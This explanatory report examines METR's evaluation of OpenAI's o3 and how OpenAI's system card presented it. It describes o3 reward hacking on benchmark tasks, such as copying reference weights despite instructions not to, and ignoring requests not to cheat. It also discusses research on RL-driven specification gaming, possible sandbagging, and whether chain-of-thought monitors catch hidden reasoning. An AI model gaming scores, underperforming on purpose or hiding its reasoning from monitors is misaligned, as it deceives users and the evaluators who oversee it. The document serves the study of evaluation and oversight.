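METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating by adding one of four to the Optimize LLM Foundry prompt and running o3 20 times with each. It recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. The fourth instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR conceded that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

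METR timed people on its tasks and paid them for good scores, but it knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Still, if the instructions had been so unclear that cheating looked acceptable, more people would probably have made the same mistake.

#### The chain-of-thought pilot

OpenAI then gave METR limited help in checking o3's reasoning. METR wrote a classifier prompt that has a language model read the task instructions, the chain of thought and the response, then estimate how likely they are to contain reward hacking. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and gave METR the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 others picked at random.

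METR confirmed that the flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about reward hacking. The reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but in every case METR examined, it closely matched o3's visible output. This supports the view that o3 cheated on purpose, because it had planned to cheat before it answered.

The pilot can't show how much cheating METR had missed. METR saw only 25 of the 2,752 cases, fewer than 1%, and most of those were the ones its own classifier had rated most suspicious. The ten random cases are too few to rule much out. Even if 5% of the remaining cases had contained hidden cheating, a random sample of ten would miss it about 60% of the time. METR was more interested in the arrangement, in which an outside group can check a model's reasoning while the developer keeps nearly all of it private.

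#### An outside replication

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a replication by a participant who had one week for the project in December 2025. The replication used Optimize LLM Foundry, where the score depends on how quickly the training script runs. A result is valid only if the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are close enough to those of a reference model. The obvious shortcut is to copy the reference weights instead of training the model.

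The participant ran o3 ten times and had GPT-5 judge whether each solution was genuine. GPT-5 judged all ten to be reward hacking. The participant then tried two additions to the prompt:

- A sentence saying that o3 couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own made no difference.
- A warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number of hacked runs to three in ten.

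A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). But the participant tested only one task, relied on one AI judge with only spot checks by hand, and used a public version of RE-Bench that may differ slightly from METR's.

The main alternative to METR's explanation is that o3 misunderstood what the task allowed. The task text partly supports this, because it says that o3 may modify anything in the folder and defines a valid score by how close the weights are, without saying how o3 must obtain them. But it also says that the script has to train on data whose contents o3 doesn't know, and copied weights would be useless for that. The sentence that ruled out copying should have removed any remaining doubt, yet o3 went on cheating. The disqualification warning worked without explaining anything about the task, so o3 must have been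 able to tell which solutions were cheating.

Unclear instructions probably explain some of METR's cases, such as those where o3 thought it was doing what the user wanted. They are not a good explanation for the tasks where o3 cheated most.

### Why models cheat

METR doesn't reward the models it tests, so a model gains nothing by cheating in an evaluation. METR explains the cheating as behavior that models learned during reinforcement learning on similar tasks and repeat in its tests.

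There is now good evidence that this kind of training makes cheating more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model was a version of the other with further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The paper used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, the model had to record sales and could meet its quota only by logging invalid ones. The version with more training exploited the settings more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

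They also found that telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced cheating in nearly every model they tested, but did not end it. The instruction almost eliminated invalid sales but made less difference in two programming settings where one of the tests was wrong. This roughly matches METR's experience with o3, although METR's instructions had even less effect. The researchers note that some settings may be ambiguous in ways they didn't catch, but they think this is unlikely to explain their results, because in most settings at least one model rarely cheated.

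Their study can't show whether training teaches models particular tricks that earned rewards or something more general about pursuing a score. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, favors the first explanation. Gui gave 20 hard problems from large software projects to newer coding models from several companies, not including OpenAI, in an environment where the answers were impossible to find. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's history for the later fix, and others searched the whole disk. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that had leaked their answers.

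Gui had no access to the models' training, so this is an inference. Gui also counts some fairly ordinary actions, such as listing the installed software, as the most severe kind of cheating, which may inflate the results. But the models cheated mostly on the hardest problems, which supports METR's suggestion that difficulty helps explain o3's higher rate on RE-Bench.

In o3's case, there is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint study with Apollo Research of part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As this training went on, o3 reasoned more about how its work would be graded and searched its environment for a grader more often. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in the training environments stayed very low. If that rate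 is accurate, o3 was not learning mainly from successful hacks, at least in this part of its training. OpenAI could have missed some hacks, as METR did in April.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a later study by Apollo and OpenAI, tested the more general explanation directly. The researchers took checkpoints from the same training run and trained copies of them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

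| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Late in the run, the model's behavior depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, even where OpenAI's leadership wanted something else. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 probably depended less on the grader. METR's June examples show that the released model still cheated after safety training.

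If o3 cares more about its score than about the user's intentions, that would also explain the odd pattern in the prompt experiments. METR's requests not to cheat conveyed what the user wanted and had little effect on o3. Cheating fell by 70% when o3 was threatened with disqualification, which would have meant losing the score. However, the two experiments measured cheating differently, and nobody has yet compared both kinds of instruction in a single large test.

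## Hidden reasoning, sandbagging and the limits METR put on its conclusions

METR could correct o3's results for the reward hacking it found, but not for sandbagging, which would make o3 look less capable than it was. METR did not think o3 was especially likely to be sandbagging, but warned that "this evaluation setup would not catch this type of risk." METR had no access to o3's chain of thought, only limited information about the model, and no forecast of how capable it was supposed to be.

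### What METR lacked

METR could see the commands o3 ran and the answers it submitted, but not its reasoning. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR wrote that this reasoning probably contained important information for interpreting the evaluation results. If o3 abandons a task halfway, it may have run out of ideas, misread the instructions or decided that a poor result would serve it better, and the visible record could be identical in all three cases. Giving up early would not look suspicious, because it is also an ordinary failure that METR had often seen in o1.

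A small calculation shows how little the visible output can settle. Let $s$ be the probability, before any test, that a model is sandbagging, and $d$ the chance that an evaluator would notice if it were. If the evaluator never raises a false alarm and notices nothing, the probability of sandbagging falls to

$$\frac{s(1-d)}{1-sd}$$

Suppose an evaluator's initial estimate of the probability that a model is sandbagging, $s$, is 5%. If a sandbagging model's output would reveal it one time in ten, finding nothing in the output should lower the estimate only to about 4.5%. If its chain of thought would reveal it eight times in ten, finding nothing there should lower the estimate to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the values, finding nothing is stronger evidence against sandbagging when the evaluator had a better chance of catching it.

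Zvi's extracts don't specify what other information METR wanted, but METR's later work gives some idea. When METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist." According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR made a similar request when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, to confirm assumptions it expected to be "load-bearing."

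How the developer trained the chain of thought is an obvious candidate for such an assumption. In the worst case METR described in June 2025, a model penalized for detected cheating learns to disguise or leave out its misaligned reasoning. An outsider who reads a harmless chain of thought can't tell whether the model had harmless intentions or had learned to write harmless text. The developer knows what it penalized during training, so access to the reasoning is more useful when the developer also explains how it trained the model.

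The forecast gives an evaluator something to compare a score with. METR wrote that it might worry o3 was "playing dumb" if it discovered that the predicted time horizon was much longer than the measured one. If OpenAI had expected six hours, for example, METR's 90 minutes would have been two doublings short, or 14 months of progress at the long-run rate. Such a shortfall would be a reason to investigate but not proof of sandbagging, because METR's simple scaffolds or an overoptimistic forecast could also explain it.

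METR's own forecast was the trend in earlier models' time horizons, and o3's measured horizon was above it. This is mildly reassuring, because if o3 was sandbagging, its true horizon would be even further above the trend. But the trend does not account for how OpenAI trained o3 or how much computing power it used. OpenAI could have made a better forecast from that information, although METR's extracts do not show whether it did.

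### The argument about sandbagging

METR's reasoning, put in order, runs as follows:

1. Like o1 and o1-preview, o3 probably does enough hidden reasoning to consider whether it is in a test and decide how well to perform.
2. It already games its scores, even when it clearly understands that neither the user nor OpenAI wants this.
3. It might therefore misbehave in other ways, whatever it or its developer says about its intentions.
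4. One of those ways would be to underperform now for the sake of some later goal, which METR compared to getting high scores on future tasks.
5. Without the reasoning or a forecast, METR could not distinguish a model that did this from a model with less ability.

So a low score cannot rule out hidden ability. The argument doesn't require that o3 was sandbagging, or even that it was likely to.

The link between cheating and sandbagging is the weakest, because cheating raises a score and sandbagging lowers it. A model that takes every point it can get seems unlikely to underperform on purpose. METR connected the two by supposing that o3 might care about future scores, but sandbagging for that reason would take more patience and planning than any of the hacks METR described. A model that labels its own code a "cheating route" is not being very careful about how it appears to evaluators. Zvi,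 who was alarmed by nearly everything else about o3's behavior, thought it fortunate that models were not yet waiting to misbehave until they had reason to think nobody would catch them.

Training also gives some reason to doubt that o3 sandbagged. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so training should weaken any habit of holding back. To sandbag only in evaluations, o3 would have had to distinguish METR's tasks from its training tasks. METR thought the two were probably quite similar, which makes it more likely that o3 tried to score well on METR's tasks, as it did in training. Still, OpenAI's joint study with Apollo later found that o3 reasoned more about how its work would be graded as its training went on, so it is plausible that o3 could recognize a test.

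The best evidence that o3 could sandbag was in OpenAI's system card. Directly after METR's passage, OpenAI reported Apollo's finding that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged evaluations or sabotaged tasks when this helped their goals and they could plausibly deny it. OpenAI did not connect the two passages. Apollo had nudged the models toward a goal, whereas nothing in the available extracts suggests that METR's tasks gave o3 a reason to do badly. Both models also scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests. So although testers had seen o3 sandbag, the finding doesn't suggest that it deceived METR.

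#### Would the chain of thought have helped?

Access to the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini would probably have helped METR check for sandbagging. For GPT-5, METR used an AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. In a separate study, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Underperforming convincingly on an hour-long programming task seems likely to require that kind of reasoning too, though a model that just put in less effort might leave fewer traces.

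OpenAI's own evidence supports this. In the section it added to the web version of the card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought were substantially more informative than monitors with access only to its actions. It scored them with a measure that combines how often a monitor catches the target behavior and how often it correctly clears a model that did nothing wrong.

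OpenAI also tested whether o3 could follow users' instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. Its score approached 1% for longer chains. A model with so little control over its reasoning text would probably have difficulty keeping a long-running plan out of it, although following a user's instruction is not quite the same as hiding something on its own initiative.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says that several outside groups had received direct access to chains of thought, which let them identify sandbagging or scheming "that might only be discernible through reading the chain-of-thought." This is close to METR's complaint about o3. METR saw a few samples of o3's reasoning in its later pilot with OpenAI, but it was looking for reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR had access to the raw chain of thought before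 publishing its results.

### How OpenAI presented these limits

| METR's April report | System card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| METR did not have o3's chain of thought | Detecting sandbagging will likely require analysis of internal reasoning | Omitted, though a reader might infer it |
| METR did not know how capable OpenAI expected o3 to be | None | Omitted |
| o3 can probably reason about whether it is in a test | None | Omitted |
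| o3 might be hiding its abilities | The findings "make salient the possibility" of sandbagging | Kept |
| Sandbagging is not especially likely | None, only that METR noticed no sign of it in o3's outputs | Omitted |
| This setup would not catch sandbagging | Sandbagging "wouldn't necessarily be detectable" in outputs | Softened |
| Pre-deployment capability testing is not sufficient by itself | Tests after training allow only "limited safety assurances" | Softened |

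OpenAI was fairly open about sandbagging. It defined the term, tied it to METR's findings and warned that the absence of visible signs proved little, although the risk was speculative and few readers would have missed it. OpenAI also omitted METR's opinion that sandbagging was not especially likely. Including that opinion would have made o3 look better, so the omissions don't all favor OpenAI.

OpenAI described the problem as if it came from the difficulty of the subject. It wrote that detecting sandbagging will probably require internal reasoning and that o3's outputs might not reveal sandbagging, but it did not mention that OpenAI had the reasoning and METR did not. Readers may guess from these two statements that METR saw only outputs, but they still would not know whether anyone could have shown METR more.

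OpenAI mentioned the context it gave METR to help interpret the results, which makes its omission of the limits METR complained of more noticeable.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to withhold the chain of thought, since it could help competitors imitate its models. METR acknowledged this concern when it proposed forms of monitoring that would limit the risk of leaking intellectual property. The concern may justify withholding the reasoning, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't mention that decision in the system card.

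### Why METR thought capability testing was not enough

METR's statement that pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy repeated a position it had taken three months earlier in a post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The post criticizes several company policies for focusing on testing before release, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and applies the same criticism to METR's own past work. It compares these tests with crash tests for cars and checks for choking hazards, which suit products whose main risk is to the consumer. On its website, METR says the post explains why pre-deployment testing is "not an adequate framework for AI risk management."

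An AI model can be dangerous before its release, whereas an unsold car endangers few people outside the factory. Weeks or months before the public gets access, the model's developer may already be using it to write code or run experiments, and somebody could steal it. A test just before release comes too late for those risks, however well it is done.

Capability tests can support a strong safety argument, since a model that is unable to do serious damage is safe whatever its motives. But that argument needs an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR's tests of o3 gave only a lower limit. METR had the same problem with o1-preview in 2024, when it found that the model did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

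OpenAI gave a narrower version of this warning in its system card. It wrote that capability evaluations "after a model has been fully trained" let third parties give only limited assurances, and it suggested testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for elicitation gaps. These suggestions are sensible, and the first partly answers METR's concern about timing. But OpenAI limited the problem to third parties, whereas METR's statement applies equally to a developer that relies on its own tests. OpenAI did much the same with o3, whose release depended on whether its capabilities reached a threshold. All three suggestions would improve capability tests, but METR's point was that even good tests need to be combined with other evidence. The Decoder quoted METR's sentence in its news article, so its readers got a stronger warning than readers of the card.

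METR has since acted on this view. It said in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its risk assessments would draw on real-world impacts, extrapolation and information requested from companies, as well as capability tests. Its current proposal for assessing loss of control, published alongside its list of evaluations, focuses on what happens inside AI companies. The proposal covers incidents involving a developer's own agents, whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, whether those agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

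### The sentence on catastrophic risk

OpenAI's most reassuring statement in the METR passage is that METR "does not consider these results to indicate that o3 poses significant catastrophic risks." OpenAI added that METR thought the results underscored the need for more robust and comprehensive evaluation frameworks.

Zvi's extracts from METR's own report don't include this judgment, but they cover only part of the report, so the omission is no reason to think OpenAI invented it. The Decoder similarly reported that METR did not consider the evidence sufficient to label o3 inherently dangerous. But The Decoder also used OpenAI's system card, so it may have been paraphrasing OpenAI.

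METR had made this kind of judgment before. In *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*, a February 2025 post archived by Longterm Wiki, METR considered large risks from that model unlikely, based mainly on its general understanding of AI models rather than on its test results. If METR reasoned the same way about o3, the sentence in the card gives too much credit to "these results."

Despite the gaps in METR's access, several things could still support a conclusion about catastrophic risk. One is o3's time horizon, which was short enough that better elicitation could lengthen it considerably without changing the conclusion. Sandbagging is harder to allow for, because METR had o1 as a rough guide to how much elicitation might improve performance but no comparable guide to how much sandbagging might reduce it.

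A very large hidden ability would, however, be hard to conceal from everyone. OpenAI's own tests found o3 weak at open-ended research, and its employees presumably used the model before release. For such an ability to stay hidden, o3 would have had to fool OpenAI as well as METR, or OpenAI would have had to keep quiet about what it saw. This is a reasonable argument that o3 was not hiding dangerous abilities, and probably a better one than any METR could have drawn from its own scores. But it depends on OpenAI's evidence, which METR had seen only in part.

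OpenAI's literal claim is only that the results do not indicate a significant risk, which is compatible with everything METR wrote about the limits of its conclusions. Many readers will take it as the stronger claim that the results indicate there is no significant risk, particularly in a safety document where it appears under the name of an independent organization.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements with no right to publish its findings, it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its work to inform the decision to release the models. The o3 evaluation was an improvement because METR published its findings, but METR still lacked important access.

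### Is a summary with a link enough?

OpenAI can make a good case for its approach. A system card covers dozens of tests and cannot reproduce every outside report, so OpenAI labeled the summary as its own and linked to METR's report twice. Its November 2025 post described system card summaries and testers' fuller publications as parts of the same transparency effort. The arrangement also worked as intended at least twice. Because METR was able to publish, Zvi could compare the texts and correct the reward hacking rate, and The Decoder could report a warning that OpenAI had weakened.

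The case against it is that the card has a much larger role than the reports it links to. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an effort to score AI companies on their openness, quotes the o3 card as its evidence on how OpenAI acquires training data. This example is unrelated to METR, but it shows how researchers use system cards as the official record of a model. Someone using the card that way has no particular reason to suspect that the METR passage lacks anything important. At the second link, OpenAI describes METR's report as a source of "additional methodological details," and most people wouldn't look there for a warning about what the results mean.

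A system card also tends to keep its findings as they stood at launch. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports slightly lower deception rates than OpenAI's GPT-5 card, because Apollo Research had since adopted a stricter definition in one of its tests. Apollo also withdrew its view that one correlation was clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better when it suspected it was being tested.

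The linked report is not always complete either. OpenAI requires outside testers to submit publications for review and approval, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Lucas Sato of METR said the public version of METR's GPT-5 report left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. It is unknown whether METR had to cut anything from the o3 report.

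A summary can reasonably leave methods, examples and secondary results to a linked report, because readers who want them know to follow the link. This works less well for limits on the conclusions, since readers who don't know about a limit have no reason to look for it. Lack of space is also a weak excuse, because OpenAI could have written "METR did not have access to o3's chain of thought" in ten words, next to its sentence about the need to analyze internal reasoning.

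## How long METR had, and the dispute over shortened safety testing

METR had access to o3 and o4-mini for three weeks before their release and wrote that it had evaluated them "in a relatively short time." OpenAI's system card says the work "spanned 15 days," without saying whether that was long or short. Five days before the release, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a story Goldbach (2025) reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. METR's experience supports only part of that story, although its remark about the short time seemed to confirm it.

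### Three weeks or 15 days

The three-week figure comes from Zvi's account of METR's report. It is compatible with OpenAI's 15 days, because three weeks contain 15 working days. The models came out on Wednesday, April 16, so METR would have received access around March 26.

OpenAI may instead have meant calendar days, which is the more natural reading of "spanned." METR would then have finished around April 9, with about a week left to write up its results. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of testing periods, METR later received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and had preliminary results on August 1. That was six days before the release, the same gap that fifteen calendar days of work on o3 would have left. Both explanations are guesses, but under either one METR had between two and three weeks.

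OpenAI therefore kept the duration and omitted METR's opinion of it. Few readers know how long such an evaluation normally takes, so they can learn little from the number alone. METR's report mentions the short time alongside the simple scaffolds and the expectation of higher performance, which explains why it matters. The system card mentions the 15 days in a sentence about the results and context that OpenAI shared with METR. There the figure looks like a detail of their cooperation, and nothing suggests that it limited the evaluation's results.

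### The versions METR tested

Between them, OpenAI's outside testers received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but OpenAI's passage on METR mentions only early checkpoints. METR may never have received the launch candidates, or may have received them too late to test. OpenAI may also have described METR's work imprecisely.

OpenAI could keep training a model after METR received it, which might make it more capable or change how it behaves. Time spent testing an earlier checkpoint counts as time spent on the public model only if the two are nearly the same. If they were not, METR tested the o3 that people used for less than 15 days, and possibly not at all.

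"Earlier" could mean a few days or several months before the final version. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes the checkpoints it gave to outside testers of image-related risks as "near final" and says those testers received several versions over the testing period, but it does not describe METR's checkpoints that way.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff had already told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. METR later found similar reward hacking in the released version of o3, which is the best available check on OpenAI's claim for that model. The finding supports the claim with respect to cheating, but it doesn't show that the two versions were equally capable. The practice wasn't new, since METR had also tested an earlier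 checkpoint of o1.

Zvi had a related complaint about o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to release within a few weeks. Zvi thought OpenAI probably already had o3-pro internally, and wanted separate tests for it or a very good explanation of why it didn't need them. Even if METR's checkpoint was identical to o3, its results could not show what o3-pro could do.

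### How METR's time with o3 compares

METR had more time with o3 than with other models it had tested shortly before. It received a GPT-4.5 checkpoint only a week before that model's release in February 2025. The table compares this with other testing periods, most of them from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
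| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months before release, according to the Financial Times' sources |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | About 10 days of access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | A checkpoint one week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Access three weeks before release |
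| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | U.K. AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days of work |

Some of these figures count days of access before release and others count days of work, so they are not strictly comparable. They also leave out how many people worked on each evaluation and how much of the model they could use. Still, METR had access to o3 for three weeks, about three times as long as it had for GPT-4.5 and twice as long as it had for o1-preview.

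The o1 evaluation is harder to place, because METR's figure of three engineer-weeks measures effort and not elapsed time.

GPT-4's six-month testing period is by far the longest in the table. It may not reflect how long METR itself had, since the newspaper's sources were describing testers in general. METR later said that it had lacked the access needed to evaluate GPT-4 properly. By the time it tested o3, it had a large set of timed tasks, an automated way to run them and permission to publish. An outside tester could therefore learn more about o3 in three weeks than about GPT-4 in a much longer time, though it also had to understand a far more capable model.

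### From the Financial Times to TechCrunch

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times published a story by Cristina Criddle citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that the tests had become less thorough and that staff had too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with o3, which it hoped to release as early as the following week. One person testing o3 called this "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. Another, who had tested GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

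Several outlets repeated the story within hours, in articles including *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They relied on the Financial Times, so they don't count as separate evidence. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also mentioned a report from 2024, the year before o3 came out, that OpenAI had rushed the launch of GPT-4o and sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

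Zvi also responded before METR published anything. In *OpenAI #13*, he wrote that nobody could do this kind of testing properly in days, because people need time to think, probe the model and build tools. He thought some great people were working on safety at OpenAI, but that the company was asking them to do the impossible.

After METR's report came out on April 16, Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch wrote that METR had had "relatively little time" to test the model. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, which appears to be a rewrite of the TechCrunch story, connected METR's remark to the Financial Times report and to competitive pressure. It also described METR's testing of o3 as notably shorter than its testing of o1.

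That comparison may be a misreading. In the passage Zvi quotes, METR mentions o1 to show how much elicitation can improve a result, and doesn't say how long it had with o1. METR may have compared the two periods elsewhere in its report, but the quoted passage is not evidence that it had less time with o3.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, replied to Wiggers that it takes time to work out how to bring out risky behavior, so short tests could cause a "systemic misunderstanding" in which people think models are safer than they are. He thought METR's results already showed large gains in capability and were probably underestimates. Zvi agreed and called the testing period "clearly inadequate," but credited OpenAI's staff with a stronger effort than many others.

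METR's report was therefore new evidence in an argument that was already under way. It was better sourced than the Financial Times story because a named organization was describing its own work. But it did not match the story's most striking detail, that some testers were getting less than a week. METR had three weeks, and if the dates above are right, it had already had the models for about 16 days when the story appeared. The testers in the story must have been other people, unless the sources meant only time with the final version.

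### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly by automating tests. It said it tested its models thoroughly and reduced their risks, especially catastrophic ones. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still rigorous and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were unfair.

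These replies are consistent with each other if less time doesn't mean less testing. Safety depends on how much of the model's behavior the testers examine, not how long they take. If a computer can run tests overnight that once took a team a month, a company can shorten its schedule and still test more. In its evaluation of o3, for example, METR recorded more than 1,164 attempts at its tasks over 15 days, or nearly 80 a day, which would have been impossible if staff had had to supervise and score each one by hand.

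OpenAI could also argue that the last weeks before a release are a small part of its safety work. Lama Ahmad, who works with outside testers at OpenAI, wrote when o3 came out that launches "are only one moment in time for safety efforts." Altman defended the company more broadly in an interview at the TED conference that April, saying that OpenAI often slows down when a model isn't reliable enough and that its record of releases was good. Zvi, who discusses the interview in *OpenAI #13*, agreed about the record for earlier releases but not for recent ones.

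Automation works well for tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring, but it helps less with the work that METR ran short of time for. METR's staff had to read suspicious runs to decide whether o3 had cheated, and elicitation requires engineers to study how a model fails before they can get it to perform better. Automated tests also cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The tester who said that GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find was describing the discovery of such dangers.

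A separate complaint concerned OpenAI's promise to fine-tune models for some tests. This means training a copy of a model on specialized data, such as virology, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent and with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the safety report for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its promise, and that without such tests AI companies might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

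OpenAI responded that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best available and that it described them openly. It did use "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse dangerous requests, for o3's biology tests. This removes one reason a test might underestimate a model, but it is not the same as giving the model extra training in virology.

### Whether testing had become shorter

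Critics claimed that testing time had shrunk, that it was now too short, and that competition was the reason. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The first claim is well supported for OpenAI as a whole. Eight people told the Financial Times it was true, and OpenAI conceded in its reply that its testing took less time than before, disputing only what this meant for safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly." A company that releases models more often has less time to test each one, though release cycles are not the same as testing periods.

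How much testing time shrank is less certain. The contrast between "months" and "days" depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model for which the newspaper gave a specific longer period. GPT-4 may have been unusual, and the 2024 report about GPT-4o suggests the change came well before o3.

METR's report does not support this claim. METR could have meant "relatively short" compared with the time a thorough evaluation needs. It had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, up from one week with GPT-4.5 and about ten days with o1-preview, and it later had four weeks with GPT-5. METR's record alone suggests that its access to OpenAI's models was getting longer during the first eight months of 2025.

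In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so they could not run large evaluations even in the days they had. Axios did not name these testers or say which companies they meant. The number of days can be misleading, since a tester may get less done in two weeks of restricted access than in one week of unrestricted access.

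### Whether three weeks was enough

The answer depends on the conclusion, because more time would have improved some of METR's results and done little for others.

| What METR wanted to know | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|
| o3's time horizon with simple scaffolds | Not much, since METR's later estimates were similar |
| The best performance o3 could reach | Yes, because METR did no elicitation |
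| How often o3 cheated | Yes, because staff could have read more runs |
| Whether o3 was sandbagging | Not much without access to its chain of thought |
| Whether o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless elicitation had improved o3 far more than it improved o1 |

METR's report therefore partly supports the second claim. METR said it expected more elicitation to improve performance, and it gave the short time as one reason its measurement might be low. It called the limitation minor and did not say that the time was too short for its conclusions; "clearly inadequate" was Zvi's judgment.

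METR's elicitation was limited by more than calendar time. METR spent three engineer-weeks on o1, and one engineer working on nothing else could have matched that during the o3 evaluation. But someone has to run a new model on the tasks and find its weaknesses before an engineer can build a scaffold to address them. METR also had two models to test and a report to publish on the day of release. An earlier start would have helped with all of these problems, including those a larger team would not have helped with.

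Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest for dangers that testers have to discover. A simple model shows why. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find a particular dangerous capability on any day, and that finding it takes them $\tau$ days on average. The chance that they find it within $t$ days is then

$$P = 1-e^{-t/\tau}$$

If $\tau$ is 60 days, roughly the two months in the GPT-4 account, testers have a 95% chance of finding the capability in six months, a 30% chance in three weeks, and a 22% chance in 15 days. Automation and experience would have to make discovery 12 times as fast for 15 days of testing to give the same chance as six months.

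This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. The GPT-4 tester mentioned those capabilities because they took so long to find, and testers presumably found others in the first week. Later teams also knew what to look for. But the calculation still shows how much automation would have to speed up testing to make up for the shorter time. OpenAI published no figures on how much faster automation had made its tests, so outsiders could not judge whether the gain was anywhere near large enough.

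Short testing also tends to make a model look safer than it is, as Ó hÉigeartaigh said. Testers who run out of time miss some of a model's abilities but seldom report abilities it lacks. Undetected reward hacking is a partial exception because it makes a model look more capable, but it probably had little effect on o3's time horizon.

METR's report describes only METR's evaluation. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's own tests, which determined whether o3 could be released, were long enough, so people who cited it as proof that OpenAI had tested o3 too quickly went beyond its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff had also been given just days for recent evaluations.

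### The role of competition

The third claim is plausible, but METR's report contains no evidence for or against it. In the available extracts, METR doesn't say why it had three weeks or whether it asked for more.

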